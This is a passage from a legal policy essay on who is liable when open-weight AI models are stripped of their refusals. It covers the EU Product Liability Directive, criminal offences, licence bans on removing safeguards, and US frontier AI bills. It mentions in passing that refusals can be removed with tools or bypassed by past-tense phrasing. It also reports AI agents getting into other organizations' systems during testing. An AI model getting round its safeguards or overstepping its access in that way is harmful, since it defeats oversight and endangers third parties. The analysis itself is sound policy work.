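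If a court accepted the stripped model as a product, the plaintiff would have an unusually good argument that its design was defective. Many states ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, and plaintiffs often hire engineers to propose one. Here the original model is a safer design that already exists and is free to download. The modifier could answer that a model without refusals is a different product for different customers, as a convertible is different from a car with a roof. That answer is more convincing for a tool sold to security testers than for a chatbot anyone can download.

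### The European Union's new product liability rules

European law defines the position of modifiers more clearly. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

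Information is not a product under the directive, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A file of weights is hard to classify because it is a list of numbers that does nothing until another program loads it, but those numbers determine nearly everything the model does. A court would probably treat a ready-to-run model as software, since the directive is concerned with software that causes damage when it runs.

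#### The modifier as manufacturer

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. A modification is substantial if the applicable product safety rules treat it as such. Where those rules set no threshold, the modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way not "foreseen in the manufacturer's initial risk assessment". It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

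Removing refusals clearly meets the second condition, but modifiers could dispute the first. OpenAI foresaw that people would strip gpt-oss of its safeguards, and it simulated such an attack before release. Read literally, the directive might therefore let a modifier avoid the manufacturer's role because the original developer had been careful. A court could prevent this result by taking "foreseen" to mean that the developer had planned for the change as part of the product's normal life. The German government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), supports that reading because it uses *vorgesehen*, which is closer to "provided for" than to "predicted".

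The requirement that the change happen outside the manufacturer's control raises a similar problem. Under the directive, a manufacturer keeps control over modifications it authorizes or consents to, and an open licence usually lets everyone modify the model. If that general permission counts as consent, liability may shift back to the original developer. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a manufacturer does not consent to someone else's component merely by making its addition technically possible or by not prohibiting it. This only partly answers the question, because an open licence goes further and permits changes.

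Modifiers who win these arguments may still count as manufacturers under the ordinary definition, which includes anyone who develops a product or presents themselves as its maker by putting their name on it. Huihui-ai, for example, puts its account name in the titles of its models.

#### The redistributor's position

Compression is not meant to change what a model will answer, so it is probably not a substantial modification. A redistributor who supplies models commercially may instead be a distributor, whose liability is much lighter. A distributor is liable only if the injured person cannot identify a responsible business in the EU and the distributor fails, within one month of a request, to name one or to name its own supplier. Redistributors' pages usually link to the account of whoever made the model, but a pseudonym may not be enough to identify anyone. A redistributor in Europe who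 is the first to bring a foreign modifier's model to the European market might also be an importer, who is liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU.

#### The kinds of damage covered

The nurse's claim would also fail under the directive, which does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article for companies that sell AI agents, makes the same distinction. If the fraudster had instead used the stripped model to write malware that erased the nurse's family photographs, her loss would at least be of a kind the directive covers.

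She would then have to show that the stripped model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public at large is entitled to expect. The hobbyist's warning would not be a complete answer, since warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A disclaimer could not limit the hobbyist's liability to her either. But a court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which one recital links to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Writing malware to attack strangers is predictable but unlawful, so it may not count as such a use.

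Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the accompanying example is a hacker who exploits a security flaw. But victims of crime must first prove a defect, and the malware writer exploited no flaw in the stripped model, which did what its maker intended. The directive fits better where a stripped chatbot harms its user, for instance by encouraging a depressed person to self-harm. The user's family could argue that the public expects a chatbot not to do that. The modifier could reply that the user chose a chatbot labeled as having no limits, and a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

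Where the directive does apply, claimants have advantages that American plaintiffs may lack. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several businesses are liable, each can owe the full amount. These rules make it easier to prove a claim against a known defendant, but they don't reveal who is behind an anonymous account.

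### When sharing a free model becomes commercial

These questions will probably never arise for most hobbyists. The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies "outside the course of a commercial activity", and describes such software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use, change and redistribute. Some open-weight models may not qualify, because their developers restrict certain uses or publish only the weights. Even then, a manufacturer who never placed the product on the market is exempt, and a product reaches the market only through commercial supply. A hobbyist's liability therefore depends almost entirely on whether the activity counts as commercial.

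The recitals answer some cases directly and leave others to the courts:

| How the modifier offers the stripped model | What the directive provides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Free upload to a public repository, with no income | Not supply on the market unless it is part of a commercial activity | Excluded |
| Free release by a non-profit organization | Not commercial in principle | Usually excluded |
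| Paid download or subscription | Supply for a price is commercial | Covered |
| Free download in return for personal data used for advertising | Commercial, unless the data serve only security, compatibility or interoperability | Covered |
| Free release that promotes a company's paid service | Free supply can still have a business character | Probably covered |
| Free download with a request for donations | Not mentioned | Uncertain |
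| Free download from a page that carries advertisements | Not mentioned, apart from the rule on personal data | Uncertain |

Donations are the most important gap, since huihui.ai asks for them. Under a recital in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, accepting donations that exceed a product's costs may be a sign of commercial activity, while accepting them without intending to make a profit is not commercial. Boone, a programmer, emphasizes in *No good deed goes unpunished*, an essay on liability for free software, that money alone does not determine whether an activity is commercial under that law. If courts took the same approach to product liability, a modifier who collected a few hundred dollars toward computing costs would be safe, but one who lived off donations might not be.

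The exclusion seems less likely to protect businesses that give models away. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian software maker, does not expect it to cover a free tool on a company's website, though he is not certain (*Neue Produkthaftung*). He also advises anyone who reworks an open-source project and supplies it to customers to expect a manufacturer's responsibilities. On that view, Venice would have difficulty using the exclusion for a new model stripped of its safeguards that it commissioned for its paying customers, even if it also let everyone download the weights for free.

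Open-source groups worried about the boundary early on. The Eclipse Foundation (2023) complained in a comment on the draft that the phrase about commercial activity made the exclusion unhelpful in practice. The final text gives volunteers some protection, because contributing to a project or placing it in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying the market. If a business puts a hobbyist's free model into a commercial chatbot, the text also lets an injured person claim against the business but not the hobbyist.

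### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A directive binds member states, and each must turn it into national law. Germany's parliament passed its new act on October 8, 2026, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the German rules apply from December 9 and exclude non-commercial open-source software. The government's February bill followed the directive closely, including on substantial modification.

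Austria was late in passing a law to implement the directive. Its justice ministry's draft was open for comment until November 12, and Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament on December 4. Until a country passes its law, an injured person generally cannot use the directive directly against a private individual or company. The delay should not lead to very different rules, because member states may not provide more or less protection than the directive does.

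The old rules still apply to products already on the market. The models in the 10a Labs data date from early March 2026 or before, so the new directive does not cover them in that form. A model substantially modified after December 9 would count as a new product. It is less clear whether the directive applies when a redistributor only compresses an older stripped model after that date.

The European Commission also proposed a law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's harmful output. The directive might have helped people like the nurse, because national fault-based law sometimes covers losses that the product rules leave out, but she would still have needed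 to show that the hobbyist was at fault.

In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full set of rules.

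The debate was officially about a global framework for AI, but much of it concerned the withdrawn directive. By early December the Commission had not proposed a replacement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest in liability to incidents in which companies' AI agents reportedly got into other organizations' systems during testing. A law written with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind might not cover people who alter someone else's model and share it for free.

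### Crimes that depend on purpose

Criminal law does not depend on a victim finding a defendant who can pay. English law already has offenses for supplying the tools for a crime, but they depend on what the supplier knew or wanted, or on what the tool was for. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offense to make, adapt or supply an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. An article can be a computer program or data. The hobbyist in the invented case adapted the model to answer everything and did not particularly want anyone to commit fraud, so a conviction is unlikely.

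The Computer Misuse Act goes further, since a supplier need only believe that misuse is likely. It is more sensible to read this as a belief that misuse is likely given what the tool does and who is likely to receive it. Someone who publishes a stripped model to 10,000 strangers might well believe that at least one of them will try to hack something, but if that were enough, the publishers of Metasploit would be criminals too. EU law on attacks against information systems is narrower, because it covers programs designed or adapted "primarily" for such offenses and requires an intention that someone will use them that way.

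Section 72 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* made it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. The thing can be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. People who possess or supply such a thing, but not those who make it, have a defense if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the offense applies to individuals and companies.

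The offense may not yet be in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) gave June 29 as the date the whole Act would take effect, following royal approval on April 29. But in July the official legislation website still listed section 72 as prospective, with no starting date.

Once the law applies, the clearest target will be someone who trains an image model on abuse material so that it produces more. A general-purpose language model without refusals is a much harder case for prosecutors. It cannot generate images, and although it might write instructions for an image model, the modifier did not adapt it for that use. An image model with every content filter removed falls between the two. The modifier could claim to have removed the filters to allow lawful adult images, and prosecutors would need evidence of a different purpose.

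Marketing can provide that evidence. If the hobbyist had advertised the same file as a tool for writing bank scams, with sample messages and tips on choosing victims, the advertisement would help prove that the hobbyist intended buyers to use it for fraud. Advertising it for breaking into computers would similarly help prove intent under the Computer Misuse Act. Someone who republished the file with that description could hardly claim not to know what it was for. The nine dedicated malware generators that 10a Labs found on GitHub are therefore much more exposed to liability than the thousands of models labeled "uncensored". A modifier who wants to help criminals can avoid creating this evidence by describing the model neutrally, and prosecutors would then have to look for evidence of intent in private messages, payments or the model's training data.

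## The case for licence terms that forbid removing safeguards

Liability and criminal law usually apply after someone has used a stripped model to do harm. The original developer can try to prevent the stripping itself by forbidding it in the licence for the weights, as Meta does for its Llama models. A developer can add such a term to its next release without a new statute.

Governments have shown some interest in this approach. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, asked about the risks of open models in 2024. Meta cited in response the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. The agency later suggested that a government body could review and approve licences before developers release weights. California's AI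 Transparency Act already uses licences to protect the marking of AI-generated content. Companies covered by the Act must require licensees to keep a model's marking function, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. A legislature could apply the same rules to a model's refusals.

### How a licence could bind a stranger

Copyright gives the author of a work control over copying and adapting it, so the author can attach conditions when permitting others to do so. A person who breaks a condition may lose that permission, and further copying is then infringement even if that person never agreed to the conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source software licence can work this way.

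A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, but it does not require the developer to own a copyright. Clicking a button can be enough to show agreement. The developer can reach people who get the model from someone else by requiring everyone who shares it to attach the same terms.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) combines all of these methods. People accept it by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement and a notice of Meta's copyright. The name of a new model made from Llama must start with "Llama". If someone breaches the agreement, Meta can terminate it, and that person must then delete the model.

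### What the main licences forbid

The Llama licence also requires people to follow a separate acceptable use policy. Meta's *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 forbids taking or facilitating any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". The Llama 4 policy, reproduced in AboutCode's licence database, contains the same clause, and Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires people to follow that policy.

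A modifier who removes Llama's refusals appears to break this rule. The ban on facilitating might also cover a redistributor who compresses the stripped model, or the author of a program such as Heretic. But the clause appears in a list of ways to violate the law or other people's rights, so a modifier could argue that it covers only circumvention that is already unlawful. The clause also has no exception for research, so read literally, it would forbid a scientist from removing a model's refusals to study how they work.

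Responsible AI Licences, often called OpenRAIL, generally let people modify a model but forbid a list of uses. One licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, forbids using the model to give medical advice. Someone who removed a model's safeguards but never used it in a forbidden way would probably comply with such a licence.

Google used to take an approach closer to Meta's. Its *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, still apply to older Gemma models, and people accept them by using a model. Anyone who passes on a model or a modified version must include the agreement. The agreement restricts uses such as sexual chatbots, and Google's accompanying policy also covers attempts to get around safety filters. For its newest model family, Google switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), Google praises the licence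 for its "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development".

Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence are called permissive because they allow almost anything. The MIT licence grants "without limitation the rights to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute" and sell the work. People who share the work must keep the licence text and the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to state prominently if they have changed a file. Someone who removes the refusals from an Apache-licensed model and shares it must therefore disclose that it has changed, but need not say that the refusals are gone.

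Permissive licences now cover most of the families that people strip:

| Models | Licence | Restriction on removing refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 | Meta's community licences | Yes, through the use policy |
| Older Gemma models | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes, through the use policy |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Mistral Small 3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 | None |
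| GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai | MIT | None |

Of these five families, only Llama and the older Gemma models carry a restriction. Licences vary within families, and some other Mistral and Qwen models have come with limits on commercial use. Qwen alone accounts for about 30% of the stripped repositories in the 10a Labs data, so terms like Meta's would not cover a large share of these repositories even if courts enforced them perfectly.

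Meta has also changed its licensing. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, under Apache 2.0, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". A usage policy may still apply, since *Meta AI*, a page by the model-hosting company Baseten, mentions one. If that policy banned removing safeguards, it would be hard to reconcile with a licence that lets everyone modify the model.

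These releases run against an earlier trend. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that licences without use restrictions were losing share of Hugging Face downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. But that study appeared in 2025, before Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer. Developers have commercial reasons to choose a permissive licence, because companies already know its terms and their lawyers have less to check. Use restrictions may also disqualify a developer from the EU AI Act's exemptions for free and open-source models.

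### Whether copyright protects weights

Henderson, a computer scientist and legal scholar at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that developers own any copyright in their models' weights. If they are right, nobody needs a developer's permission to copy or alter the weights, so the licence conditions lose most of their legal force.

Henderson and Lemley's main argument concerns authorship. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have exercised creative control over a work. It refuses to register images that an AI system makes from a written prompt, because the person gives instructions and the system determines how to carry them out. They argue that training a model is similar, because engineers choose the data and the method but an automated process sets billions of numbers. American copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights may be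 only a procedure for turning an input into an output.

Copyright protects compiled computer programs, even though they are also long strings of numbers that no human wrote directly. Henderson and Lemley distinguish them from weights because a compiler translates source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such human-written original. Developers could instead claim the weights as a compilation of their training data. But they rarely own that data, and a company that argued its model contained copies of it would help the writers and artists who make the same claim in their lawsuits against AI companies.

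A developer probably owns the copyright in the software it supplies for running a model, but this gives it little control over people who modify the model, because they can run the same weights with other software.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) take a different view of the law in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*. They treat models as software components and note that courts have enforced open-source conditions through copyright. They argue that a person who fails to meet a licence's conditions may have no permission to use the model at all. But the cases they cite involved code that people had written, so those cases don't answer Henderson and Lemley's objection about authorship. Developers' best reply is perhaps that refusals reflect more human judgment than the rest of a model, since people write prompts meant to trick the model and rate its answers. Even so,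 the training process sets the weights that produce the behaviour those people chose.

Copyright law also forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. A developer might claim that trained-in refusals are such a lock and that the modifier broke it. Henderson and Lemley think this claim would probably fail. An open-weight model has no lock on access, and refusals mostly prevent harmful answers, not infringement of the developer's copyright. People also get past refusals by accident, for instance by phrasing a question in the past tense, so a court may not consider them an effective lock.

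### Contracts without copyright

A developer without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law may block the claim. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims are equivalent.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms that came with a database even though copyright did not protect the data. It reasoned that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. But in 2022 the federal appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim by Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own. Genius had accused Google of breaching its terms of service by copying its transcriptions. The court held that Genius was trying to control copying,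 which is a matter for copyright law.

In 2024, a California federal judge went further, ruling that the social network X could not use its standard terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own. X had sued Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts from the site. The ruling does not bind other judges, but it matters for Llama because Meta's licence sends every dispute to California courts.

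Henderson and Lemley expect terms about responsible use to do better than terms that keep out competitors. A ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy and has little to do with copying. The ban on removing safeguards is harder to classify because its purpose is public safety, but it forbids modification, an act that copyright controls. This would help Meta in a copyright case, where a court looks for a connection between the broken condition and the owner's exclusive rights. It could hurt Meta in a contract case, because the claim would look more like a copyright claim presented as a contract claim.

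### Whether the modifier ever agreed

Suppose Ana downloads a Llama model from Meta and clicks "I Accept". She uploads a copy to another site without the licence. Ben downloads that copy, removes its refusals and publishes the result. If Meta owns a copyright in the weights, it has a claim against Ben, who had no valid permission to copy or alter them outside the licence. If Meta has no copyright, it can sue only for breach of contract, and Ben has no contract with Meta. Meta could sue Ana for leaving out the licence, but she did not remove the safeguards.

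The clause in Meta's licence that treats use as acceptance probably would not bind Ben either. American courts usually enforce terms only against people who had reasonable notice of them. Meta would have a better case if Ana had kept the licence file and the name "Llama", since Ben could then hardly claim he didn't know about the terms. Enforcing the licence as a contract therefore depends heavily on whether people who re-share models pass the licence on.

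Modified models often do not keep the licence of the model they came from. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the labels of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared models with the ones they came from. The licence differed in about 48,000 (15%) of 320,065 such pairs. The changes were mostly from restrictive licences to permissive or other open-source ones. When a modified Gemma model had a different licence from its parent, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions.

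The 15% figure probably understates the problem for restrictive licences, because more than 60% of the licences on the site are permissive and modifiers have little reason to change those. A new label does not prove a breach, however, since a modifier might keep the original agreement in a file the researchers did not examine.

For *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that load popular Hugging Face models, and found 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 35.5% of these, the application's licence conflicted with the model's. Most of the conflicts occurred when an application with a permissive licence used a model with an AI-specific licence, the category that includes use restrictions. Only 0.4% of applications built on models with AI-specific licences had a licence of that type.

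That result probably overstates the problem. A programmer can publish their own code under the MIT licence while the model keeps its original terms, and a program that only downloads Llama from Hugging Face does not redistribute it. The number also depends on which rules define a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules from a European Commission licensing tool, which do not cover AI-specific licences, the share fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

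In a 2026 audit, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels for the licence documents themselves. They found that 95.8% lacked the full text of the licence, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a model had both, 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Yet 74% of the applications had proper documents for their own code. Programmers evidently know how to include a licence, but Hugging Face lets them pick one as a label without adding the file.

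These findings are discouraging for anyone who hopes a licence can pass a ban from one user to the next. Permissive licences require little more than copying a text file, and most uploaders don't do even that. None of the three studies reports separate figures for models with their safeguards removed, but the makers of those models have an additional reason to drop Meta's terms, which forbid removing safeguards.

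### Damages and defendants

Even if Meta finds a modifier who clicked "I Accept" and a court upholds the contract, Meta must show what the breach cost it. Meta gives Llama away, so it has lost no sales. In the invented fraud case, the nurse bears the loss. Meta could point to damage to its reputation, but would struggle to put a figure on it.

A successful copyright claim would largely solve this problem. American courts can award up to $30,000 for each work infringed without proof of loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. But the owner must normally have registered the copyright before the infringement began, and copyright may not protect weights at all.

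A court order to stop distributing the model would be more useful to Meta than money, at least against someone it can identify, but it would do little about copies other people had already made. An uploader abroad who uses a pseudonym is harder to reach. Meta would have to get the person's identity from the host, win in California, and then ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment. Henderson and Lemley point out that the largest AI companies can afford lawyers, so cost alone does not explain why they have not tried. But spending heavily to stop one hobbyist makes little sense when anyone can make another copy without safeguards in minutes.

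The Llama licence requires anyone who accepts it to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over that person's use or distribution of the model. This could be worth more to Meta than damages for breach. If the nurse sued Meta, the company could try to recover its costs from the modifier. The requirement protects Meta rather than the nurse, and only if the modifier has money.

### Developers' record of enforcement

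American copyright law also lets an owner ask a website to remove infringing material without first identifying the uploader. Meta sent takedown notices in March 2023, after copies of its first Llama model had spread beyond the researchers it had approved, but gave up as the model spread further and some recipients contested the notices. Meta was objecting to unauthorized copying, not to the removal of safeguards.

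When Henderson and Lemley published their paper in December 2024, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms on responsible use. Companies that run closed models had only suspended accounts. Developers had not sued even over clear misuse, such as people using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which its licence prohibited. The San Francisco City Attorney, however, used California's consumer protection law to sue companies that ran websites for making such images with altered open models.

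Developers may also have strategic reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbid automated copying. If Meta persuaded a judge to enforce the Llama terms against a stranger, website owners could cite the ruling against AI companies. If Meta lost, the ruling could weaken the terms it uses to protect Facebook and Instagram from such copying.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. They worry that private terms let companies restrict competition and discourage honest research, and they report that some companies have used their terms to intimidate people looking for flaws in models. A statute could include an exception for researchers, and it would bind Ben whether or not Ana passed on the licence.

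A ban that no developer enforces could still affect a lawsuit brought by someone else. Under the EU's product liability rules, a developer's consent to a modification could shift liability from the modifier back to the developer. Meta's clause on safety measures would help it in such a case, because the clause is good evidence that Meta did not consent to the removal of Llama's refusals. Google has no such clause for Gemma 4.

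## The case for holding the original developer responsible

When a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0, it gives everyone permission to change the model, including by removing its refusals. The developer knows that some people will do this, as OpenAI's warning about gpt-oss shows. The developer also chose the training data and ran the safety tests, so it knows more about the model than anyone who downloads it. It usually has more money too. If the retired nurse in the invented fraud case won $40,000, OpenAI could pay her, but the hobbyist in Ohio might not be able to.

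Once a developer releases a model's weights, no one controls every copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer therefore has to find any danger before release, which is a good reason to place a legal duty on it at that stage.

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarizes the group's model bill, which would make developers who release weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative model. The liability would last for five years after release. The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant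 disruption of critical infrastructure.

The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, activities for which the law already imposes strict liability. The comparison is inexact because strict liability for blasting normally falls on the company that sets off the charge, while the factory that made the explosive is liable only if its product was defective. When a stranger alters and misuses a model, its developer looks more like the factory.

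The bill's new liability would fall only on frontier developers, so a victim would have to rely on existing law to sue the person who removed the safeguards. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's costs, which would probably invalidate the clause in Meta's Llama licence that shifts such costs to users and modifiers.

### The cost of insuring an open release

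Critics of upstream liability reply that nobody could insure an open release. Suppose a disaster within five years would expose a developer to a $2 billion claim. The expected loss is $20,000 if the chance of that disaster is 1 in 100,000, but $20 million if it is 1 in 100. Insurers have no record of past disasters from which to estimate the chance, so they would either charge for the higher risk or refuse to sell a policy.

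A company with a closed model has a milder version of the same problem, because it can limit the insurer's losses by withdrawing the model after the first sign of trouble and can use its customers' subscriptions to pay the premium. Masnick expects mandatory safety testing to favor the largest firms, and a small developer would find unlimited liability much harder to bear than the cost of a test.

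Supporters of liability can reasonably answer that developers should pay more for riskier ways of releasing a model. But the developer of a free model would pay for the harm it does while receiving almost none of the benefit to researchers and businesses, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against the Chinese developers whose models many modifiers already use, and modifiers could turn to those models more often if American companies stopped releasing weights.

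### Court cases about removed safety guards

American courts have dealt with a similar problem with factory machines. Under the traditional rule, a manufacturer is strictly liable only if its product reaches the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a plastic-molding machine injured a worker's hand after the employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a change that destroyed a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

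This is the precedent most favorable to an AI developer, because it rejects the argument that a manufacturer is liable just because a modification was foreseeable. But the same court qualified it in two later cases. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim go forward because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost part of an arm to a meat grinder whose guard his employer had removed. The court held that a manufacturer may have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even when it is not liable for the design.

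OpenAI gave such a warning about gpt-oss, so a claim like Liriano's would be weak. A claim like Lopez's would be stronger, since developers publish weights partly so that people can modify them. OpenAI could reply that it designed the model for modification in general, but not for use without safeguards. Courts in some other states, including New Jersey, give more weight to whether the manufacturer could foresee the change, which would help the victim. All these cases involved machines and physical injuries. The nurse would still face the doubts about whether weights are a product, and under the general rules of negligence, connecting her loss to OpenAI would be even harder than connecting it to the hobbyist.

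### SB 1047's rule for derivatives

California nearly enacted a law making developers responsible for derivatives of their models. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its "derivatives" from causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

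Derivatives included exact copies, copies altered without fine-tuning and copies fine-tuned with modest computing power. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the duties. Removing refusals takes far less computing power than that, so the original developer's duty of care would have still covered nearly every copy with its safeguards removed.

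The bill would not have made the developer liable for everything done by a copy with its safeguards removed. The state attorney general would have had to show a breach of the Act, and the duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about an early draft, still concluded that the bill would effectively ban open release of models with hazardous capabilities. The post accepted this as a reasonable trade-off if the state set the threshold for "hazardous" correctly, and called for a clearer definition of derivatives.

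Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

### Modifications under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's replacement for SB 1047, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish information about risks and report serious incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's rule for derivatives and does not make developers liable for harm done with altered copies. A developer must publish a new report when it substantially modifies its own model, but not when someone else does.

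Modifications matter mainly for deciding which models count as frontier models. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, counting both the original training and any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a startup takes an open-weight model that another company trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25 more. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the fine-tuned model appears to be a frontier model.

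Whether the startup is a frontier developer is less clear, because SB 53 also requires the developer itself to have used enough computing power to meet the threshold. If the original training counted toward the startup's total, anyone who stripped a large enough model, even a hobbyist, would become a frontier developer in minutes. A court would probably reject that reading. The stripped model would then still be a frontier model, but no one would owe a new report on it.

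New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered some models made by distillation and prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that both state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers. A federal draft from June 2026 would instead count only developers with more than $50 million in revenue as frontier developers, which would exclude nearly every hobbyist.

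Illinois has since also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The threshold excludes some of the models whose safeguards people remove most often, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's model card, training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. Even if every chip had run at full speed in standard 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 7.5 × 10^24 operations, or one-thirteenth of the threshold, so neither state law treats gpt-oss as a frontier model.

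### The federal bills

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but three serious proposals were under discussion. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

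#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four other members on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. The July text adopts California's method of counting computing power almost word for word (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

It deals with open weights more directly than the state laws do. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, and releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification". The developer must then publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk covers foreseeable contributions to a disaster, so a developer could hardly ignore the likelihood that someone will remove the model's safeguards. But the text does not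 expressly require the developer to test a copy with the safeguards removed.

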